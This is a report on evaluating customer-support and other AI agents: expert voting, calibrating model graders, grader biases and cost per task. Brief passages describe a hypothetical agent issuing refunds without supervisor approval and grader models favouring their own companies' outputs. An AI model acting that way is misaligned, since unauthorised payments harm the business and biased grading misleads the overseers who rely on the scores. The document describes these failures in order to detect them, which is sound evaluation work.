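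Several voters per pair can make up for much of this. If one document in each pair really is better and experts make independent mistakes at the same rate, 71% agreement means that each expert picks the better one about 82% of the time, and a majority of three does so about 92% of the time. Real experts share habits and may want different things, so the gain will be smaller. If lawyers split evenly over two contracts even after careful reading, the contracts may be equally good, and the firm can choose the cheaper one.

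Close rankings can depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for the most influential votes on Chatbot Arena. Removing two of them, 0.003% of the total, changed the top model. This mostly shows that the top two models were nearly tied. Removing votes changed the rankings less easily on MT-bench, a smaller test with expert voters and carefully written questions, which is encouraging for a company that asks its own specialists to vote.

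How the votes are spread also matters. Researchers at the University of Michigan (2025) found that Bradley-Terry rankings were accurate only when each model had a similar number of comparisons, and that Elo rankings depended heavily on their settings. Harvey keeps the numbers even by matching every system against every other on each task. This will be harder in an arena where staff vote when they choose, particularly after a new model joins. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires at least 1,000 votes before the public site lists a model. The retailer could compare three candidates on 40 tickets with three voters per pair, which makes 360 votes, or 12 hours of work at two minutes each. That might identify a clearly bad candidate but could easily fail to show which of the best two is better.

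Even a reliable Elo rating doesn't measure how much better the winning answer was. A system that wins 70% of votes through slightly better phrasing gets the same lead as one that wins 70% because its rival missed a clause, an error that would have lost the case. De la Roche calls this perhaps the most important limit of Elo scores, and it is one reason Harvey reads the written comments. In Harvey's experience, users clearly notice a gap of 150 to 200 points, but smaller gaps often make no practical difference to them.

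### Why agents' work takes so much longer to judge

The average answer in the early Chatbot Arena data was 269 tokens, or roughly 200 words, so a voter could read two in a couple of minutes. The reports that Sun and colleagues studied averaged 13 pages and about 3,200 words, and each took an agent an average of 28.5 tool calls to produce. Reading a pair takes nearly half an hour, not counting any time spent on the code. In *GDPval*, each comparison took experts more than an hour. At an hour per vote, 5,000 votes would take one person about two and a half years of full-time work.

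Reading only the finished work is faster but can miss what the agent did. Candidate C's email to the customer with the broken coffee machine might look good, while the trace shows two refunds of $130 made without approval. To catch that, a voter would have to read both traces. The voter can't compare them line by line, because two agents may approach the same task differently. One might search for the order by email address and ask the supervisor a question, while the other starts from the payment records and never asks. A voter who gets tired halfway through will probably judge by the final message instead.

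Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, now ranks agents by looking for signs of success or failure in individual sessions instead of using paired votes. It counts whether the user marked the task as done, praised or complained about the work, and accepted the agent's corrections. It also checks how quickly the agent recovered from failed commands and whether it tried to use tools that don't exist. Because Arena assigns a model to each session at random, differences in the averages can be put down to the model. This works for Arena because its users set agents about 160,000 tasks in one week. Some of those sessions would be almost impossible to compare by hand, as 8% ended with the model reading at least a million tokens in a single turn.

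A company with far fewer tasks can still ask people to vote on the parts they can judge quickly, such as the email to the customer or the summary at the top of a report, and use code to check the agent's actions.

### Combining votes with other tests

Harvey has never relied on votes alone, and one of its own tests shows why. In September 2025, its researchers built several new versions of Vault, a product that fills in tables of answers with citations. Lawyers' votes gave a version based on GPT-4.1-mini the highest rating, 1603, ahead of one based on GPT-5 at 1549. The ratings imply that lawyers would prefer the first version about 58% of the time. But only 62% of its citations were valid, compared with 97% for the GPT-5 version, which also responded faster.

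De la Roche therefore presents the arena as a complement to Harvey's formal benchmarks, which check answers against set criteria. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that general-purpose models' scores on the original BigLaw Bench rose from about 60% in 2024 to 90%. Scores that high leave less room to tell the best models apart, but lawyers can still say which of two correct answers they would rather use. Harvey has also built a stricter test for agents. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) describes 120 private legal tasks, each with a list of yes-or-no criteria. The main score is the share of tasks on which an agent meets every criterion.

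The retailer could run its record checks first and drop any candidate that pays $260 without approval, so that a polite apology can't win it votes. Support staff would then vote on replies from the remaining candidates. They would still need to see the order details and refund policy beside each pair of replies, because a warm, well-written email that promises the money by Friday will probably win votes even if refunds take ten days.

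## Letting another model do the grading

If the retailer reruns 400 old tickets with three candidates, its support staff have 1,200 replies to read, and another 1,200 whenever an engineer changes a prompt. A model grader, often called an LLM judge, is a language model that takes the original request, an agent's output and a written standard, and returns a score or a choice. It can grade all the replies overnight and can attempt judgments that code can't make, such as whether an apology sounds sincere.

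Grading with a model is also cheap. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) collected 129,770 judgments from five models for $236.69, less than a fifth of a cent each. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues at the research institute RAND, 2026) found that a model sometimes matched or beat nonexpert people at under a thousandth of the cost. Decision models, which return a probability for each of a few fixed options instead of writing text, can cost even less. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured prices from $14 to $859 per million tasks. Some of these models are sensitive to wording, however. When Artificial Analysis reworded questions or reordered the options, one model kept its answer 99% of the time and another only 67%.

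The best evidence from a company comes from Nubank, a bank with over 100 million users. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank used model graders to screen versions of an agent that helps customers whose bank card hasn't arrived. Versions that failed fewer of the graders' checks also satisfied customers more. The two best cut the failure rate by 20 to 25 percentage points and raised a customer satisfaction score by 37 points. Another version barely improved on either measure.

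### Scoring against criteria or choosing between two outputs

A model grader usually works in one of two ways. In criteria-based grading, it checks whether a single output meets each item on a list. In pairwise grading, it picks the better of two outputs for the same task, as a human voter would, so nobody has to define a good reply first. With criteria, the retailer can see what went wrong and can add a fourth candidate without comparing it against the other three.

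For the customer with the broken coffee machine, the agent's first reply might have to meet these criteria:

- It says that a supervisor must approve the $260 refund.
- It says when the customer will hear the decision.
- It doesn't promise that the supervisor will approve.
- It acknowledges that the machine arrived damaged.

Suppose the list had instead included "sets clear expectations", and candidate B wrote, "I've sent your refund request to my supervisor and will be in touch soon." The grader might pass this reply on one run because the customer knows what happens next, and fail it on another because "soon" isn't a date. Both verdicts are reasonable, but if such replies pass half the time, two identical candidates could easily score 10 points apart on 40 tickets.

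Nubank had this problem with a check on whether its agent had collected a delivery address. The original instructions were about 12 lines long and described the address as "street, city, zip, etc." The grader failed conversations that didn't involve a replacement card, and penalised the agent when a customer simply confirmed the address on file. The revised instructions are about 80 lines long, define each part of an address and set out the decision in four steps.

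Simple yes-or-no criteria usually work better than finer scales. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), agreement with people was about 20 points higher with two levels than with three, though agreement by chance is also more likely with two. Practitioners disagree about whether to grade all the criteria together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests a separate grader for each aspect of quality, with an "Unknown" option when the grader lacks information. Dev and colleagues found that a single set of instructions produced smaller errors than splitting the criteria up. The retailer can try both on replies that its own experts have labelled.

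### Calibrating the grader against experts

Calibration starts with several supervisors, who independently mark a sample of replies against each criterion and write down their reasons. At Nubank, three analysts labelled between 90 and 888 conversations per check, and the majority verdict counted. The engineers then set part of the sample aside for a final test.

Next, the grader labels the same replies. Suppose the results for 100 replies on the criterion about promises look like this:

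| | Grader: met | Grader: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: met | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Experts: not met | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 85 replies, but much of that could be luck. If the grader passed 85% of replies at random, both sides would say "met" on 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of them and "not met" on 0.20 × 0.15 = 3%, for 71% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the grader covers. With p_o as the observed agreement and p_e as the agreement expected by chance:

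κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A grader that passed every reply would agree with the experts 80% of the time and have a kappa of 0. The table also shows that the grader missed half of the 20 bad replies, which may matter more to the retailer than either statistic.

Kappa varies greatly with the task. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 graders. The highest kappa against the expert votes in MT-bench was 0.51. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.88 but GPT-4o only 0.31.

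When bad replies are rare, one or two cases decide the result, a problem that also affected graders in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026). If 2 of 100 replies are bad and the grader correctly passes the other 98, kappa is 1 if it catches both bad replies, 0.66 if it catches one and 0 if it misses both. The retailer should add more known failures to the sample.

The engineers then read the disagreements, revise the instructions and measure again. For *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers revised the instructions about 50 times with help from a Claude agent, and kappa rose from 0.37 to 0.55. Kappa could vary by about 0.13 between runs of the same instructions, so they tested one edit at a time and ignored small differences. They also rejected edits that produced the right score for the wrong reason.

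Finally, the engineers run the revised grader on the examples they set aside. Nubank used software to rewrite its graders' instructions, guided by the analysts' written reasons, and accuracy on the address check rose from 69% to 89%. A grader that passed every conversation would have scored 78%, which is only three fewer correct answers in the 27-conversation final test. Dev and colleagues found that automatic rewriting often made graders worse, partly because it fitted the instructions to synthetic examples. Nubank may have done better because it used real conversations and written reasons.

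Checking that graders agree with each other doesn't replace checking them against expert labels. Han and Kim had a model rewrite the criteria on which five graders disagreed most. On news summaries, the graders then agreed with each other more, but their agreement with human experts did not increase. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

### Biases that can change the winner

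A grader can make many mistakes and still rank candidates correctly, as long as it makes them at the same rates for every candidate. The grader in the table passes 94% of good replies and 50% of bad ones. A candidate with 90% good replies would score about 90%, and one with 80% would score about 85%. The gap shrinks, but the better candidate still ranks first. If the grader instead passed 80% of the weaker candidate's bad replies, that candidate would score about 91% and rank first.

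A model's preference for its own work can have this effect. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, and every one favoured its own. On average, a grader ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other graders ranked it. The preference can extend to related models. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 favoured answers from two older Claude models by about 6 to 8 points more than people and unrelated graders did.

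Precise criteria reduce this bias but don't eliminate it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found it even when code could verify every criterion, though it was considerably worse in pairwise grading. On medical conversations with more subjective criteria, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. But *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found no overall self-preference in the only model tested for it.

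Pairwise graders can also favour an answer because of its position. Zarei and colleagues showed four graders the same pairs of summaries in both orders and made them pick a winner. Between 24% and 53% of verdicts flipped, depending on the grader and the layout. The graders usually favoured whichever summary stood next to the original article, although position bias is often described as a preference for the first answer. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second answer. Larger models can be biased too. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave inconsistent verdicts on 55.6% of pairs in one set of long outputs when the order was swapped. Repeating the test in the same order won't reveal the bias. Norman and colleagues found that the small model Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts each time, yet had the strongest position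 bias of all 21 graders.

Evidence is mixed on whether grading models favor longer answers. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, the longer summary won 74% of decided pairs, but 57% when all summaries of an article had to be about the same length. Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias. Differences between graders probably explain the mixed results. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared 15 graders and found that the bias was strong in cheap models and absent in the most capable ones. The older, cheaper GPT-4o-mini always chose the more elaborate of two equally good answers, although it marked down obvious padding.

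Xu and colleagues also proved that comparisons alone can't show how much of a long reply's success is due to bias. Let θ be a reply's quality, x its length and c the grader's bonus for each unit of length. The verdicts depend only on the total, θ + cx, so adding δx to every θ and subtracting δ from c leaves each verdict as likely as before. The retailer can get around this by writing a short and a long version of each of several replies, with the same facts in both. The two versions have the same quality, so a consistent preference for one must come from its length.

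### Two graders, two winners

A November 2026 comparison by AIMultiple, a technology research firm, shows how much the choice of grader can matter. In *AIM Enterprise*, Kalelioğlu describes how 16 models attempted 69 business tasks, each requiring a table in a fixed format. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 graded the answers by ranking them one column at a time, without seeing the models' names or being allowed to declare a tie.

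The two graders differed by more than a quarter of the scale on 32.7% of individual scores, and nobody has reviewed those cases. Graders that ranked at random would differ by that much a little over half the time. The ban on ties probably explains some of the disagreement, because the graders had to rank one answer above another even when the two were equally good.

Each grader also put its own company's model first. Sol placed OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra first and Opus 5 second, while Opus 5 placed itself first and Astra fourth. In the combined results, Opus 5 leads Astra by only 1.6 points. Without expert labels, nobody can tell whether the graders are biased or just have different standards. Hiding the names doesn't rule out bias, because models can sometimes recognise their own writing. The graders did agree on the top four and the bottom two, so the results are good enough for a shortlist but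 not for choosing between the two leaders.

### Whether a model should judge correctness

Some practitioners, including Databricks for its coding benchmark, refuse to let a model decide whether work is correct. Their case is strongest where tests exist, because anyone who has the tests can run them instead of asking a model. When Pombal and colleagues asked 12 models to judge whether code would pass particular tests, GPT-5 was right 97% of the time and the small model Gemma 4B 46%. A model's explanation of its score is also weak evidence that the score is right. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) found that model graders wrote sophisticated critiques while basing their scores partly on surface features.

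Many supporters of model graders accept this and run code checks first. Anthropic recommends using code where possible, models where necessary and people for occasional validation. AIMultiple gave a badly formatted table zero before either grader assessed it. But code can't easily tell whether the retailer's agent has promised a refund too soon, which is also a question of correctness, while a model grader given the refund policy can. Graders can do well on narrow questions like this. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a model and a person checked 42 specific goals in airline support tasks and agreed with a kappa of 0.84, though the sample was small.

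Supporters also suggest using several graders from different companies. This reduces the effect of each grader's preference for its own work, but each added grader contributes less information than an independent one would, because graders tend to make the same mistakes. If k graders' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent graders. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), ρ was 0.39, so the nine graders were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. On 5.1% of items, all nine were wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a different set of ten graders was equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and found that changing the model family or style of prompt didn't remove the shared errors. A capable grader from a company with no candidate in the comparison, if the retailer can find one,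 may help more than a large panel.

Position bias is easier to deal with. The retailer can show the grader each pair in both orders and count a flipped verdict as a tie. Zarei and colleagues also let graders answer "equal" and made them consider each criterion before choosing. Together, these changes cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%.

People can then review the cases where graders disagree. The delivery company DoorDash treats its model grader for code reviews as "a calibrated signal, not ground truth". Staff inspect the evidence, decide whether each finding is real and use the resolved cases to recalibrate the grader. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the cases where all the graders agree, because reviewing only the disputes would miss errors that all the graders make.

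### When a model grader is good enough

A single kappa isn't enough to judge a grader, because the result depends on what counts as the right answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median kappa of 0.78 across ten studies. In one study, a grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%. A fairer standard is how well the experts agree with each other. If the grader agrees with each of the retailer's supervisors on new replies as often as they agree with each other, replacing one of them with the grader should lose little.

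That standard is too weak for serious errors, such as promising a refund that the supervisor hasn't approved. For those, the retailer needs to know how many the grader misses, and small samples give only a rough estimate. If the grader catches 45 of 50 known failures, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%.

To choose between candidates, the retailer also needs expert labels for each one to check whether the grader is more lenient towards some than others. The most convincing evidence would be a record like Nubank's, in which the grader's scores predicted what customers later thought. Even then, the retailer should rerun the labelled sample from time to time, because providers sometimes change a hosted model without notice.

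## What one finished task costs

One agent can cost several times as much as another that does equally good work, and practitioners disagree about what to count. Developers often compare prices per token, which providers publish, so they can do this before running a test. Databricks prefers the cost per task, because agents use very different numbers of tokens on the same job. Arize, which sells software for tracing and testing agents, divides all spending by the number of successes, since a company pays for failed runs too. In OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), Sarah Friar also counts the time employees spend reviewing and repairing the work. The retailer could pick a different agent under each of these measures.

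### Working out the bill from a trace

A language model keeps no memory between calls. At every step the harness therefore sends the whole conversation again, including the instructions, the customer's message and every tool result so far. Most of this text is the same as in the previous call, so providers offer caching: they store context that the model has already processed and charge much less when the next call begins with the same text. The cost of a run is then:

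Cost of a run = sum over all model calls of (uncached input × input price + cache writes × write price + cache reads × read price + output × output price) + tool charges + guardrail calls

Calls that the agent repeats after an error count like any others.

Anthropic charges $2 for every million tokens Claude Sonnet 5 reads and $10 for every million it writes. Storing a million input tokens in the cache for five minutes costs $2.50, or 1.25 times the input price, and reading them back costs $0.20, a tenth of the input price. In this example, the agent handles the refund for the broken coffee machine in five calls: it finds the order, looks up the refund policy, asks a supervisor for approval, pays the refund and emails the customer. The first call reads 6,000 tokens. Each step then adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, 200 that the agent wrote and 800 that a tool returned, so the fifth call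 reads 10,000.

| | Tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context read for the first time | 10,000 | 2.0 cents | 2.5 cents |
| Context sent again | 30,000 | 6.0 cents | 0.6 cents |
| Output | 1,000 | 1.0 cent | 1.0 cent |
| Total | 41,000 | 9.0 cents | 4.1 cents |

Without caching, two thirds of the cost is for text already sent to the model in earlier calls. That share rises quickly in longer runs, because each step adds text that every later step must resend. A 50-call run that grew at the same rate would send 55,000 new tokens and resend 1.47 million. It would cost $3.15 without caching, 35 times as much as the five-call refund, and 53 cents with caching. Even with caching, repeated context would account for more than half the cost.

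Real agents show the same pattern. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 programming problems. Input tokens dominated the cost even with caching, and the agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical multi-turn chat about code.

The price of cached tokens can matter more than the headline price. On Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges 2.5% of the input price for cache reads, or $0.20 per million tokens. Cache reads cost the same on Sonnet 5, although ordinary input and output cost four times as much on Fable 5.2. With identical token counts, the 50-call run would cost about 2.3 times as much on Fable 5.2 as on Sonnet 5.

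Caching also makes it easy to underestimate the live cost of tasks that wait for a person. In the retailer's test, a script approves the refund at once. A real supervisor might take 20 minutes, and the cache expires after five. Storing all 9,000 tokens again on the fourth call would raise the total from 4.1 to 5.9 cents. Writing to a one-hour cache instead costs twice the input price and would bring the total to 5.6 cents.

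The remaining charges are small here but easy to forget. If the agent repeats one failed lookup, that adds a sixth call at 0.65 cents. An address service charges 1 cent, and a separate model checks the refund and the email against company policy for 0.2 cents each. These charges bring the cost of the refund to 6.15 cents, 50% more than the original five calls. Arize points out that if a model grader also scores every live reply, the bill should include its calls.

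### Why cheap tokens can make an expensive task

The best-known example comes from Databricks's coding benchmark. Gaba and colleagues note that Opus 4.8 cost about 1.7 times as much per token as Sonnet 5, but Sonnet cost more per task ($2.09 against $1.94) because it worked longer and read more, using 1.9 times as many tokens. Sonnet also passed fewer tasks (81% against 87%).

That comparison is now out of date. The ratio of 1.7 fits a Sonnet 5 price of $3 for input and $15 for output, against the $5 and $25 that Finout's *Anthropic API Pricing at a Glance (2026)* (2026) gives for the Opus generations before 5.5. Anthropic had planned to raise Sonnet 5 to $3 and $15 in September 2026, but it cancelled the increase and kept the introductory price of $2 and $10. If every token charge falls by a third, Sonnet's cost per task drops to about $1.39, well below that of Opus 4.8. Companies should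 keep the token counts from their traces so that they can recalculate costs after a price change without rerunning the tests.

Other tests support the general point that a model with a lower token price can cost more for the same work. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on a set of office tasks in February 2026. Sonnet, which has the lower token price, used 280 million tokens to Opus's 160 million, and its total bill was slightly higher.

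Token counts alone are also a poor guide to cost. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, DeepSeek V3.2 used about twice as many tokens per run as Opus 4.6 but cost 7 cents, compared with 63 cents for Opus.

A company also can't easily predict the bill. Bai and colleagues found that token use correlated only modestly with how difficult human experts thought a problem was (a rank correlation of 0.32). Models asked to forecast their own token use underestimated it. Even on the same problem with the same model, the most expensive of four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off, while the expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files. The retailer should average the cost over several runs of each ticket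 and look at traces that cost far more than the rest.

### How the harness changes the bill

Databricks also ran the same models at the same reasoning effort in different harnesses. Quality stayed the same, but the cost per task sometimes differed by more than a factor of two, mainly because the harnesses sent different amounts of context on each turn. Pi, a simple harness, sent about a third as much as Claude Code or Codex.

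Sending less context doesn't always save money. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) compared agents that search for security flaws, all using the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The OpenCode harness completed all ten tasks for $8.58, or 86 cents per success, while Cybench completed five of the same ten for $49.34, or $9.87 per success. Cybench cuts off old history, which may have made the agent repeat its analysis, but the totals can't prove that this caused the difference. Trimming can also prevent caching, which works only when a call begins with the same text as an earlier one.

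Four add-on methods for saving tokens had mixed results in the same experiment. One of them, PAgent, cut the Codex harness's cost from $21.43 to $17.00 and raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. With the EnIGMA harness, PAgent increased the cost and lowered the success rate from 50% to 30%. None of the four methods saved money on all four harnesses without reducing the number of successes.

An engineer at the retailer might also try to save money by shortening the agent's instructions. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) tested several ways to do this on 40 tasks and found no savings. One rewrite appeared to lower the success rate by 13 points, but the drop was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Changing the model had a much larger effect on both success and cost.

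### Counting only the tasks that succeed

The case for cost per successful task is that a failed refund costs money and leaves the customer waiting. The formula divides total spending by the number of successes. If every task has the same number of runs, this equals the average cost per run divided by the pass rate:

Cost per successful task = average cost per run / pass rate

At the prices Databricks used, Sonnet 5 cost $2.09 / 0.81 = $2.58 per success and Opus 4.8 cost $1.94 / 0.87 = $2.23. The gap grows from 15 cents per task to 35 cents per success. At Sonnet's current price, it costs about $1.72 per success, less than Opus. The open model GLM 5.2 cost $1.28 per task and was in the group that passed 82% to 90%, so each success cost between $1.42 and $1.56, less than either Claude model.

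Mehta (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposes a related measure called cost-normalised accuracy:

Cost-normalised accuracy = accuracy / cost per task × 100

When accuracy is written as a fraction, this metric is the number of successes that $100 buys. At Databricks's prices, that is about 45 for Opus 4.8 and about 39 for Sonnet 5. The metric equals 100 divided by the cost per success, so it gives the same ranking and has the same weaknesses, and there is no need to report both.

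Both measures can favour a candidate that fails most of the time if it is cheap enough. Arize and Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, ran ten models six times on each of 40 command-line tasks. The small open model gpt-oss-120b had the lowest cost per success, at 5.4 cents, but passed only 33% of runs. GPT-5.5 cost 63.6 cents per success and passed 67%. gpt-oss-120b solved 8 of the tasks in at least four of six attempts, while GPT-5.5 solved 25.

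A model's failures cluster on tasks that are too hard for it, and repeating those tasks mostly adds cost. Dividing the cost per attempt by the pass rate hides this, because it implies that any task can be solved with enough attempts, three on average at a 33% pass rate. In the Arize tests, gpt-oss-120b passed 65% of easy tasks, close to GPT-5.5's 69%, but 14% of hard ones, compared with GPT-5.5's 51%. The retailer should therefore publish the share of tickets each candidate solves beside its cost per success, and report both separately for routine refunds and difficult cases.

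*Claw-Eval* uses a stricter measure, which divides the cost of three attempts by the share of tasks that a model solved all three times. On this measure, Opus 4.6 cost $2.67 per task and GPT 5.4 cost $2.69. GLM 5 Turbo cost 58 cents and solved nearly the same share of tasks all three times as GPT 5.4. Gemini 3 Flash was cheapest at 31 cents, but it solved fewer than half of the tasks all three times.

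### Adding the cost of review and repair

Friar argues for counting the full cost because a cheap model may need more attempts and more checking, while an expensive one may finish in a single pass. The full cost per task is everything a company spent on the work, including employees' time, divided by the number of tasks that met its standard. OpenAI sells expensive models, so it has an interest in this way of counting, but an expensive model doesn't always cost less per finished task.

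Suppose candidate X costs 6 cents per refund and gets 80% right, and candidate Y costs 30 cents and gets 95% right. X costs 7.5 cents per successful refund and Y about 32. Now suppose an employee has to repair every failure, which takes six minutes at $30 an hour, or $3 per failure. For 100 refunds, X costs $6 for the model and $60 for repairs, a total of $66. Y costs $30 for the model and $15 for repairs, a total of $45, so Y is cheaper once repairs are included.

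If repairs took only two minutes, or $1 each, X would cost $26 and Y $35. The break-even point is the extra cost per task divided by the extra share of successes:

Break-even cost of a failure = (0.30 − 0.06) / (0.95 − 0.80) = $1.60

The retailer should choose Y if a failure costs it more than $1.60, or a little over three minutes of staff time. Checking every reply adds the same cost to both candidates, so it doesn't affect this choice unless Y proves reliable enough for staff to stop checking.

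The largest part of the full cost is often the least certain. The model's bill comes from the trace, but the minutes spent on repairs are usually estimated, and someone who already favours a candidate can adjust the estimate to suit. Friar suggests recording whether each result was ready to use, needed correction or had to go to a person. If supervisors also note how long each correction took during a trial, the retailer can use measured times in the formula. It can then check whether the winner changes over a plausible range of repair times.

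The calculation also holds only if somebody notices each failure. If an agent wrongly pays out $260 and nobody notices, the loss equals the cost of more than 4,000 runs at 6 cents each. A low cost per task therefore doesn't justify accepting a candidate that breaks the refund limit.

### Reading a chart of cost against quality

Published comparisons often plot each candidate as a point, with cost along the bottom and quality up the side. A candidate is on the Pareto frontier if no other candidate is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Any candidate off the frontier is a poor choice on these measures, because another offers better quality for no more money or the same quality for less.

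Results from ITBench-AA, a benchmark of IT operations tasks described on Hugging Face, show how this works. Gemma 4 31B scored 37% at 14 cents per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 30% at $2.23, so Pro Preview is off the frontier. GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both scored 40%, but GLM cost $1.23 per task and Flash cost $1.70, so Flash is off the frontier too. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 47%, at $5.38. Of these five, Gemma, GLM and Opus are on the frontier.

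The break-even formula can show which of the three to buy, which the frontier can't. Opus 4.7 costs $4.15 more per task than GLM-5.1 and scores seven points higher. If the score is roughly the share of tasks solved, each additional success costs about $59. That price may be well worth paying to repair a failed payment system but far too high for answering a delivery question.

A published Pareto frontier is worth checking against the numbers. Mehta marks an agent called ReAct-GPT-o3 as Pareto-optimal, with 68.7% accuracy at 31 cents per task. But the Domain-Tuned agent in the same table reached 70.3% at 27 cents, and was also faster, more reliable and better at following policies. Mehta leaves Reflexion off the frontier even though it had the highest accuracy, 74.1%. At $5.12 per task, Reflexion would rarely be worth buying, but it belongs on the frontier because no other agent in the table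 beat it on both cost and accuracy.

Combining models can also beat any single model on the chart. Arize used its results to simulate a system that tries a cheap model first and moves up through three more expensive ones until an attempt passes. The simulated system reliably solved about 32 of the 40 tasks at 52.5 cents per success, better than GPT-5.5 alone on both counts. A sequence of all ten models cost $1.32 per success, more than any model on its own. This approach depends on knowing when an attempt has failed and being able to undo it. The retailer could discard a cheap model's bad email draft, but it would find it harder to reverse a mistaken refund.

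### Rippling's payroll tests and the price of waiting

Rippling's study, published in August 2026 by its president and chief product officer, Matt MacInnis, adds waiting time to the comparison. The tests used real personnel, payroll and financial records, with about 2,100 graded attempts for each of the 15 models. Tasks ranged from counting employees by department to raising salaries, scheduling a termination and entering payments from a spreadsheet. SaaStr gives these results for the main contenders:

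| Model | Pass rate | Cost of the test suite |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 88.7% | $621 |
| Grok 4.5 | 89.1% | $791 |
| GPT-5.5, low reasoning | 88.8% | $1,308 |
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 89.5% | $1,435 |
| Opus 4.6 | 91.0% | $1,453 |
| Opus 5 | 89.3% | $2,509 |
| Fable 5 | 88.8% | $4,359 |

Fable 5 cost seven times as much as GLM 5.2 for almost the same pass rate. Token prices explain much of the difference in cost here. Grok 4.5 and Opus 5 each used about 600,000 tokens per task, but Opus 5 cost more than three times as much. Rippling had spent five months fitting its instructions and tools to Opus 4.6. MacInnis estimates that this gave the model a quality advantage of a point or two, which could account for most of its lead.

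The dollar figures are hard to convert into a cost per task because SaaStr defines them as the cost of running "the full set of tests once", which may or may not mean all 2,100 attempts. At 601,000 tokens each, 2,100 attempts by Grok 4.5 would use about 1.26 billion tokens. Even if these were all input tokens, at Grok's full price of $2 per million they would cost $2,524, over three times the reported $791. Either caching cut the bill substantially or the $791 covers fewer attempts. Dividing $791 by 2,100 gives 38 cents per attempt, but the true figure could be much higher. The ratios between models are safer to use, provided every figure covers the same tests.

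The web framework project Ruby on Rails (2026) avoids this ambiguity by reporting both what it spent and how many runs that paid for. In August 2026 it ran eight models three times on each of 21 coding tasks, for a total of 504 runs costing $491, or 97 cents each on average. Three weeks later, it added GLM 5.3 Flash, which passed 52 of 63 runs for $3.31 in total, or about 6 cents per success. GLM 5.3 Flash matched the pass rate of Grok 4.6 at one fifteenth of the cost, which shows that a cost comparison can become outdated within a month.

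In Rippling's tests, no other model beat GLM 5.2, Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning or Opus 4.6 on both cost and pass rate, so these four form the frontier. GPT-5.5 at low reasoning is off it because Grok had a slightly higher pass rate and cost much less, but it joins the frontier when waiting time is also counted. On the slowest tenth of tasks, GPT-5.5 at low reasoning took 130 seconds, compared with 154 for Opus 4.6 and 243 for GLM 5.2. SaaStr recommends GPT-5.5 at low reasoning for speed, Opus 4.6 for accuracy and GLM 5.2 for price. It leaves out Grok 4.5, which is on the frontier, though Grok's 0.4-point lead over GLM 5.2 in pass rate may be due to chance.

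SaaStr looks at the slowest tenth because the waits that make customers give up may not show up in an average. In a live chat, a customer who sees nothing for four minutes may leave and contact the retailer again, so staff handle the same refund twice. The repeated work can easily cost more than the model saved. A customer who wrote by email is unlikely to notice whether the agent took two minutes or four, so GLM 5.2 becomes the obvious choice. Finout reports that Anthropic charges half price for batch processing, which suits work that can wait even longer, such as sorting last month's complaints. It is less suitable for a refund because each call depends on the result of the one before.

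### Measuring the cost of live tasks

In a private test, every candidate attempts the same tickets, so it is clear where a task begins and ends, but this is less clear in live sessions. Arena, which analysed more than 1.7 million sessions with agents, splits each session wherever the user moves on to something new. If a user spends four turns getting an agent to rearrange a piece of music for the violin, Arena counts all four as one task.

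Arena counts at most the first three tasks in each session. Later tasks cost more because the agent carries over context from earlier ones, and people stay longer with models they like. Averaging all tasks would make popular models look more expensive. Arena also shows costs and a frontier at each of the 25th, 50th and 95th percentiles, so users can see what a short, typical or very long task costs.

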